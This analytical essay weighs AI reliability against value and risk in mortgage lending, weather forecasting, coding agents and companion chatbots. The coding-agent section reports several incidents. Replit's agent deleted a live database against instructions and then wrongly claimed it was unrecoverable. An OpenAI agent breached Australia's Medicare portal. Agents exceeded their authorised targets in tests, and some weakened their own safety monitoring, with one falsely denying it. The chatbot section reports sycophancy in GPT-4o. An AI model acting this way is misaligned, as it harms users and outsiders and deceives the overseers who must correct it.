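Lenders use a lot of AI, but people still do much of the work of approving a mortgage. Ivey (2025) reported in *Many Lenders Starting Slow With AI Adoption* that AI had become normal in the industry but that many lenders hesitated to rely on it to make new loans. In January 2026 Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, added machine-learning models to Desktop Underwriter, its tool for assessing applications, according to WTOP's *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem* (2026). American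 Banker describes a possible future in which AI runs the whole approval process and answers borrowers almost instantly.

Production costs also suggest that automation has yet to save lenders money. National Mortgage Professional's *The Race To Reinvent Mortgage Origination* puts the cost of producing a loan at nearly $12,000, compared with an average of $7,472 between 2008 and early 2024. Staff pay is the largest part. Higher interest rates have also left lenders with fewer loans to spread their fixed costs over, so the increase doesn't show that automation has failed.

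Borrowers may not want full automation yet. In PwC's *Consumer Lending Radar Survey 2026*, about three quarters were concerned about AI making lending decisions, and a clear majority preferred a person to be involved in final approval. Automation has gone further in some other kinds of lending. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* describes an article by the co-founder of the Egyptian lender MNT-Halan, who wrote that the company has automated more than half of its loan approvals. Small consumer loans probably have fewer of the complications that held up Wentworth's start-up.

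### AI weather models and the value of extremes

Traditional weather models start from an estimate of the current atmosphere and solve physical equations to calculate what happens next. AI models learn this step from examples. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, usually from 1979 onwards. The model takes the weather at one moment and predicts what it will be some hours later, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own prediction as the next starting point. It can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based system needs a supercomputer.

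Much of a forecast's value comes from predicting rare events, because extreme weather usually does the most social and economic damage, as Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* Communities build and prepare for the weather they have seen, so they need the most warning when the weather is about to break a record. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its WeatherNext model can give an extra day's warning of a cyclone.

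Ordinary forecasts are valuable too, for instance to farmers and airlines. Weather centres began using AI models while researchers were still arguing about how well the models predict extreme weather. The value of an AI weather model therefore depends less on handling rare cases than the value of a driverless taxi does, and the model can be useful before it handles those cases well.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

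*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that AI models fail on rare cases. It compares three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The study divides the world's land into small grid cells and identifies weather in 2020 that broke a cell's 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. It found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can account for many of the heat records.

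Averaged over all weather, the AI models did better than HRES on wind, and all but Pangu-Weather did better on temperature. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every forecast length. The AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the previous record was broken. The published version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), attributes this to AI models learning from past weather and extrapolating poorly beyond it.

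The main comparison measures errors only where a record was broken, so it does not penalise a model for forecasting records that never happen. Zhang and colleagues discuss this weakness and also ran tests that do count false alarms, in which HRES still performed better. But Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, found more mixed results in forecasts for 2022. In the table, "missed" is the share of actual records that a model failed to forecast, and "false" is the share of its record forecasts that were wrong.

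| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Cold: missed | Cold: false | Wind: missed | Wind: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% | 91% | 68% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% | 96% | 76% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% | 90% | 36% |

HRES misses fewer records partly because it forecasts more of them. For heat, it forecast about 52% more records than occurred. The best model depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous heatwave than to warn of one that never comes.

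The AI models in the table also give a single forecast, and training on squared error pushes that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, and the record is 41°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 40°C, which is below the record even though there is a 50% chance of breaking it. A fairer test checks whether a model gives a sensible probability of breaking the record.

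Newer AI models do this by producing an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same time. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. For the AI ensembles, the figures were 9–17% and 11–21%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the AI models still had better overall scores for extremes.

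These figures compare the forecasts with ECMWF's own estimate of the weather. Against temperature readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles still did better, missing 50–52% of records while the physics ensemble missed 62–63%. Forecasts for whole grid cells miss local peaks, which may partly explain these misses. The improvement looks much smaller against the station readings than against ECMWF's estimate.

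*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found that, with ERA5 as the truth, four AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble on both heat and cold records. On wind, three did better two days ahead and one did much worse. But for heat records two days ahead, about 99% of the improvement from WeatherNext 2, one of the four, came from cases in which no record fell. It gave fewer false alarms but was hardly better at predicting the records that happened.

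AI models now seem able to forecast at least some unprecedented temperatures. A local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the world that is in the model's training data. The evidence is weaker for wind. Both ensemble comparisons cover only one year, and neither tested extreme rain.

### Whether a bad forecast creates danger

A forecast cannot cause a heatwave, but people may die if it leads a city not to prepare for one. To judge how much danger AI adds, we have to compare the harm from relying on its forecasts with the harm from relying on the forecasts people would otherwise have used.

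Adding an AI model to an existing one carries much less risk than replacing the existing one. If a weather service replaced HRES with GraphCast, the share of heat records it missed would rise from 47% to 70%, as the table shows. If it kept HRES and issued a warning whenever either model forecast a record, it would miss at most 47%. It would also give more false alarms, which could lead people to ignore warnings, so forecasters would still need to use judgement.

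New forecasts also give a weather service chances to correct a mistake before the weather arrives, but this doesn't always work, and physics-based models can fail too. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every forecast in the physics ensemble, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. A weather service can use each kind of model to catch some of the other's mistakes.

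### How a risk tail could appear

Harm stays limited in these two fields because people can wait or use another source, one error usually affects few people, and different institutions make different mistakes. Some of these protections could disappear as AI gets better and cheaper.

A government might, for instance, save money by shutting down its physics-based models. Zhang and colleagues recommend running both kinds, and their co-author Sebastian Engelke said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. The newer ensemble results weaken this argument for heat, but most AI models also still take their starting conditions from a physics-based system, so shutting it down would remove their input as well as a check on their output. Models that work directly from observations are beginning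 to appear, and they will make it easier to do without physics-based models.

Weather services could also come to miss the same events. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models tend to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. Google DeepMind has made its cyclone model open source, which should help services that cannot afford a good model of their own. But if a whole region relied on one model and it missed a cyclone, no neighbouring service would have a different forecast that could prompt a warning.

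The same problem could arise in lending. Suppose each lender wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only one good applicant in 1,000 who tries three lenders is wrongly refused by all of them. If all three use the same model, one in ten is, and trying another lender no longer helps. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter is a shared tool that could have this effect, though nothing so far shows that its new models do.

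Shared mistakes in approving loans could be worse. US lenders made about $2.4 trillion of mortgages in 2025, so a shared error that let through bad loans worth 1% of the total would affect $24 billion of lending. The same error at the largest lender alone would affect about $1.6 billion. When many borrowers default together, forced sales can push down house prices and increase the losses on other loans, as happened in the United States after 2007. A weather service can check its forecast within days, but a bad mortgage may take years to fail, and lenders may keep approving loans with the same faulty model until then.

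## Coding agents: products that sell before they are reliable

A coding agent is an AI model that works on software by itself. It reads and edits files, runs the program and uses the result to decide what to do next. It makes many mistakes, but programmers had ways of dealing with mistakes long before AI. Automatic tests catch some, and a colleague who reviews the change catches others. Version control, which keeps every earlier state of the code, lets a team go back when both have missed a mistake.

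With these safeguards, an agent can be worth paying for even if it fails more than half the time. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Suppose such a task costs $300 in a programmer's time, an attempt by the agent costs $20, and checking the result costs another $50 in the programmer's time. If the result is bad, the programmer does the task by hand. At a 46% success rate, each attempt costs $70 and saves an average of $138 in programmer time. At 23%, it saves an average of $69 and roughly breaks even.

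If one attempt in a hundred leaves an error that the check misses, the average gain of $68 disappears once such an error costs $6,800. A misplaced button on a web page costs much less than that, while a lost customer database can cost far more. How reliable a coding agent must be therefore depends heavily on the customer's tests and backups, and also on which jobs the customer hands over. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users.

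### What customers get for their money

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the agent Claude Code, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, though that total includes much besides coding. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The answers are hypothetical and come from employees of a company that sells agents, but these are very large sacrifices for a tool that fails on half of a morning's work.

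Studies of programmers' output have more mixed results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. That is a good sign for quality, but with twice as many changes, the same share means about twice as many reversals. Reversals also leave out the faulty changes that nobody noticed.

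Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. One likely reason is that people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide what to build, and more code means more to check. If so, an agent reliable enough to need little checking would be worth considerably more than today's agents. Coding agents would then have a value tail, but their makers can earn billions before the agents become that reliable.

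Two years earlier, in 2024, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel complained in *All the existential risk, none of the economic impact* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that AI had introduced a new danger to humanity in exchange for almost no economic benefit. He cited an analysis by The Economist that found no visible effect on productivity. He also proposed a "supply paradox", in which AI learns best from plentiful kinds of data, but plentiful things tend not to be worth much.

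Programming was an exception, because public code is plentiful and programmers are expensive. One of Hoel's readers replied at the time that an AI dangerous enough to worry about would have to be very good at things like coding, and so would be economically useful. Coding agents have since earned enough revenue to contradict the claim that nobody would pay much for AI. Hoel's point about productivity could still be right, since customers can spend heavily on code that leads to few new products.

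### The danger threshold and the usefulness threshold

In July 2026, John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor made a related argument in the Financial Times, which India's chief economic adviser summarised in Mint. Burn-Murdoch argued that AI becomes dangerous long before it becomes useful. In his account, AI can do large-scale harm with only a reasonable chance, say one in two, of succeeding at the software tasks in a cyberattack, but to replace workers it has to succeed nearly every time at a wide range of tasks, including dealing with people and the physical world. O'Connor inferred that AI may already be dangerous but still too unreliable to be useful in many fields. She asked whether AI companies should therefore work on reliability instead of ever greater capability.

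A one-in-two chance of success is enough for an attacker because failed attempts do the attacker little harm. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance, at least one of five will succeed 97% of the time. But a programmer with good tests can also run the agent five times and keep a version that works. Near-perfect reliability is necessary only when nobody can easily tell a good result from a bad one. The column's contrast therefore holds when agents replace programmers, since that removes the person who checks the work, but not when agents help them.

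The measurements most directly relevant to the argument come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures how hard a task is. The agent usually works several times faster than the expert.

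To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and measures each task's length as the average time of those who succeed. It runs the agent six times on each task, then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the two lengths were very different for Claude Opus 4.5. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% figure comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and the 80% figure comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam also estimated an 80% figure for real work inside OpenAI.

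| Agent and tasks | About 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks | roughly 16 hours | 4 hours |
| OpenAI's agents on its own research work | 2–4 hours (46%) | about 16 minutes |

These figures support Burn-Murdoch. In each row, the tasks the agent completes half the time are between four and fifteen times as long as those it completes 80% of the time. An 80% success rate is also far below what an employer would accept from an unsupervised worker. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, objects on these grounds to the excitement about METR's chart. He calls 50% a low bar and notes that there are no data at 95% or 99%.

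METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result, but its curve can still be used for a rough estimate. On that curve, Claude Mythos Preview has 1:1 odds of success on a 16-hour task and 4:1 odds on a task a quarter as long. If the odds keep improving in proportion as tasks get shorter, they reach 99:1 when the task takes about ten minutes. This extrapolates well beyond the data, but it suggests how much harder near-perfect reliability is to achieve than an even chance of success.

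### How small failures add up

Small failure rates compound over a long task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, mistakes at different steps are independent, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 37% of such tasks (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

| Share of 100-step tasks completed | Failure rate allowed at each step |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69% |
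| 80% | 0.22% |
| 99% | 0.01% |

Raising the completion rate from 50% to 80% requires cutting failures per step to about a third. Raising it from 80% to 99% requires cutting them by a further factor of 22. Tests help a great deal. If they let the agent catch and repair nine out of ten wrong steps, its reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and it completes 90% of the tasks.

If the failure rate per step were constant, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview comes close to that ratio, but Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. Tasks of the same length evidently differ in more than the number of steps. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the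 rest. Running it again could therefore raise its success rate from about half to at most about two thirds. Repeated attempts help both attackers and programmers much less than they would if the attempts were independent.

### How far the task lengths carry over to real work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) revised METR's estimates in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Reliability has been following quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, added to METR's list in December 2025, had an even chance of finishing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By May 2026 the list included Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded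 80% of the time on tasks almost as long.

The speed of this growth is better established than any single horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

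Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Claude Opus 4.5's 27-minute horizon falls in the range where difficulty barely changes with task length, so a slight change in success rate moves the horizon a lot.

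Real work poses a bigger problem. Naam extrapolated METR's chart to current models and got 80% horizons 33 times as long as the one for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google, which was about nine minutes. Part of the gap comes from how METR measures human time. Its contractors are new to each task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the test horizons would be three or four times too long for real work, where instructions are vaguer and success is harder to define.

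METR's new tasks that call for judgement support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its own staff could use, and the staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). So agents that can complete a week-long programming task are still not good enough to replace Epoch's staff, which is roughly what one would expect from the Financial Times column.

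### Whether buyers hold back unreliable agents

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried because they expect firms to keep unreliable AI away from work where errors have serious consequences. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a "capability-reliability gap", in which a system may be able to do a task but fail too often for anyone to depend on it. This gap has been a major barrier to useful agents. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, companies have to make agents reliable before they can sell them for important work, which also makes the agents safer.

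Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most of these still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, since nobody can test a complex model in every condition in which it will be used. They add that regulators often enforce this caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. Some of the caution therefore comes from law, and markets without such a regulator might have less of it.

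One of their own examples also shows how buyers can misjudge a tool's reliability. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. In the tests, the tool could use the fact that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer. Hospitals presumably wanted a reliable tool as much as any customer could, but they had no way to know beforehand that this one was unreliable.

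Some evidence suggests that people who use AI for computing work avoid the riskiest tasks. In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues had six AI models rate 609 tasks from 27 computer occupations, with human experts checking a subset. Each task got one score for the risk AI adds and another for the time or money AI saves after the cost of expert oversight. The savings score was high for 39 of the 74 low-risk tasks, 233 of the 461 medium-risk tasks, and only one of the 74 high-risk tasks.

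Chawla and colleagues matched conversations with Claude to these tasks. Most of the matched conversations concerned medium-risk tasks with high savings, and very few concerned high-risk tasks, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. However, the ratings come from AI models. The savings also already subtract the cost of checking, which partly explains why dangerous tasks score lower.

Chawla and colleagues also separate risks from incompetence, such as false information, from risks from attackers. They expect incompetence to become less of a risk as models improve, while the risks from attackers may persist or grow. The Mint article contains a similar objection to O'Connor's hope for reliability. Its author thinks commercial incentives will push success at useful tasks towards 100% but do nothing to push success at dangerous tasks towards zero. Demand for reliability can therefore plausibly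 reduce only the risks that come from an agent's mistakes.

### Accidents that fall on the customer

Even safeguards against blunders can come late. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Although he had told it not to change anything for the time being, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, which was wrong, and Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and announced changes, including automatically separating the databases developers use for testing from the ones their customers use.

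The same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out Google's Gemini CLI, lost a set of files for good. The agent tried to create a new folder, did not detect that this had failed, and moved the files to the nonexistent folder. Both accidents involved actions that version control does not cover. An agent that can only propose code changes is fairly safe because someone can reject them, but many customers also let agents run commands on live systems, where the result may be permanent.

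In these two cases, most of the damage fell on the person who had chosen the product. Customers in that position can complain, demand a fix or switch to a competitor, and Replit's quick response suggests that this pressure works. When a software firm loses its clients' records, some of the harm falls on the clients, but they can usually complain to the firm, which can complain to the agent's maker.

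### Accidents that fall on outsiders

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Some agents have harmed people unconnected to OpenAI. In June one breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

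Market demand does little to protect victims like these. The portal's operator could not switch to a better agent, because it had never bought one, and for about three months the government could not even object. The customer may also benefit from the intrusion, since an agent that gets around an obstacle by entering a system without permission may deliver exactly the work ordered. A customer who looks only at the finished work would count this as a success.

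Publicity can still give the developer a reason to act. After a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when run without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI also says that the time its staff spend on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that the growth sped up after it responded to the incident.

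A perfect score on one test designed around a known incident is limited evidence of how a model will behave in new situations. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, often does more than its users ask, according to Zvi's commentary on its release, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Most of the feedback Zvi collected was negative, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to make later models nicer to work with. Customers and outsiders both benefit from fixing this problem, since an agent that ignores the limits of its task annoys the customer and endangers other people. But customers have a reason to want it fixed only if they notice the overreach or it gets in the way of their work.

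Sometimes a developer has the incentive to fix a problem but does not know what to fix. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports two cases that OpenAI described in October 2026. In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent later falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

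## Companion chatbots: a danger found after the product had sold

A companion chatbot is an AI system people talk to for company, role-play or emotional support. Users of Character.AI, one of the best-known services, create and chat with characters, often modelled on celebrities or fictional figures. Many people also confide in general assistants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier.

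A companion chatbot has hardly any value tail, but its risk tail can include deaths. Nearly all its value comes from ordinary conversations. Unlike a self-driving car's rare failures, a bad conversation doesn't take away the value of the good ones, and most users never have a dangerous one. Character.AI's active users spend an average of two hours a day talking to its characters, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Very little of that time depends on how a character answers someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality.

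Some failures may bring in customers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people that compared flattering and more neutral AI advice about personal conflicts. The flattered participants became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice as better and were more willing to use the model again. In the earlier model of a developer's choice, earnings rise as the failure rate falls, but reducing flattery may lower earnings, in which case commercial pressure makes the product worse.

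### How approval turns into flattery

Developers usually finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

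Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.82 and the flattering one 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes its changes together had a similar effect, weakening the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Users also rate answers before some harms appear. If a chatbot praises a user for resigning in a rage, the user may press thumbs-up immediately and regret the decision a month later.

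Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests mostly covered malicious users, along with some high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, and the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI weighed the users' approval against the testers' unease and released the update.

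The release began on Thursday, 24 April 2025. The new version praised almost any idea, and there were widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

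OpenAI already knew about this danger. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its written rules for model behaviour had a section against flattery. Its staff had also discussed the problem in GPT-4o for some time. But avoiding flattery was not a condition of release, so good results on everything else were enough.

Healthy users noticed the fault and complained within days because it appeared in ordinary conversations. A fault that appears only after weeks of conversation with someone who is ill would produce far fewer complaints, and the person it harms may be the least likely to notice it.

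### How many users are in distress

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). Multiplying each share by 800 million gives the number of people. The last two columns show how often two versions of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in tests OpenAI made deliberately hard.

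| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

The three shares add up to 0.37%, but some people belong to more than one group, so OpenAI would have lost less than 0.37% of its users if all of them had left. A normal month's growth could hide a loss of that size, so the company would hardly have learned of the problem from its sales figures.

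The counts are uncertain because the signs are so rare. Suppose 400,000 users have symptoms of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 80% of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flags just 0.03% of everyone else, that adds 240,000 people. The total is 560,000, the same as in the table, but more than 40% are false alarms. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

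Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. In US government surveys, more than 1% of adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year. If people have such a plan for five weeks on average, about 0.1% of adults have one in any given week, with or without chatbots. Some of them will mention it to ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. ChatGPT may make some of them worse and persuade others to get help, but the count would not separate the two groups. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different versions of it, or no chatbot at all.

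The count does show how much the answers matter. If bad answers worsened the condition of 1% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, they would harm 12,000 people in one week.

The improved test scores suggest that a developer can do a lot to reduce such a danger once it measures it. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians and estimates that unsatisfactory answers in real conversations fell by 65–80%. These figures measure the model's answers, not what happened to the users. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable only 71–77% of the time.

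### Loneliness and dependence

Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, and some have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that time with a chatbot companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. The benefit persisted through a week of use.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer experiment, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. At the end, the people who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it, and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot. Both sets of results could be true, since a chatbot that brings relief each evening could still replace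 friendships over several months.

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at risk of an eating disorder, to either a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group. However, staff read the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed to be in danger or the chatbot answered badly, and commercial companions rarely have that kind of supervision.

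None of these studies was large enough to measure the tail risk. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a group of 981 people would include one or two with signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If a product improved the average user's mood but badly harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of this size would show only the improvement.

### Character.AI

Two former Google employees founded Character.AI in 2021, and by March 2023 investors valued it at more than $1 billion. Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* reports that Sarah Wang, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of those investors, praised companies that can build a "magical data feedback loop" by using customers' engagement to improve their models. This loop has the same weakness as the thumbs-up signal, because a conversation can hold someone's attention and still be bad for them.

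In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the lawsuit alleged the company neither offered help nor told her when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Character.AI argued that the US constitution's protection of free speech barred the claim, but the judge let the case proceed.

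Other families sued, and in early 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the cases. The settlements did not establish whether the chatbots caused the deaths. Kentucky sued in January 2026. Pennsylvania followed in May, alleging that a chatbot had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

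A year after Garcia's lawsuit, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). The change took effect in late November 2025. The Kentucky Attorney General complains that the company left other features open to minors, including Stories, where they can set up romantic scenarios between characters. Two months after the change, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its own AI characters, which had been criticized for flirtatious conversations with minors (Fox Business, *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul*).

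These restrictions made Character.AI's product less appealing. Of its 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million belong to people who gave an age under 18, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), and other minors have presumably lied about their age. By May 2026, many of the remaining users were furious about guardrails, advertisements and limits on use, according to 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*. Making a companion chatbot safer can therefore annoy its existing customers, whereas making a driverless taxi safer attracts more of them.

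Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming legal expenses as well as the price of computing and staff. It would have lost money even without the legal costs, so the bankruptcy does not show that lawsuits made the company pay for the harm. According to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*, it spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its best month's revenue was $5.3 million. With about 12 million active users, that was about 44 cents from each of them for some 60 hours of conversation.

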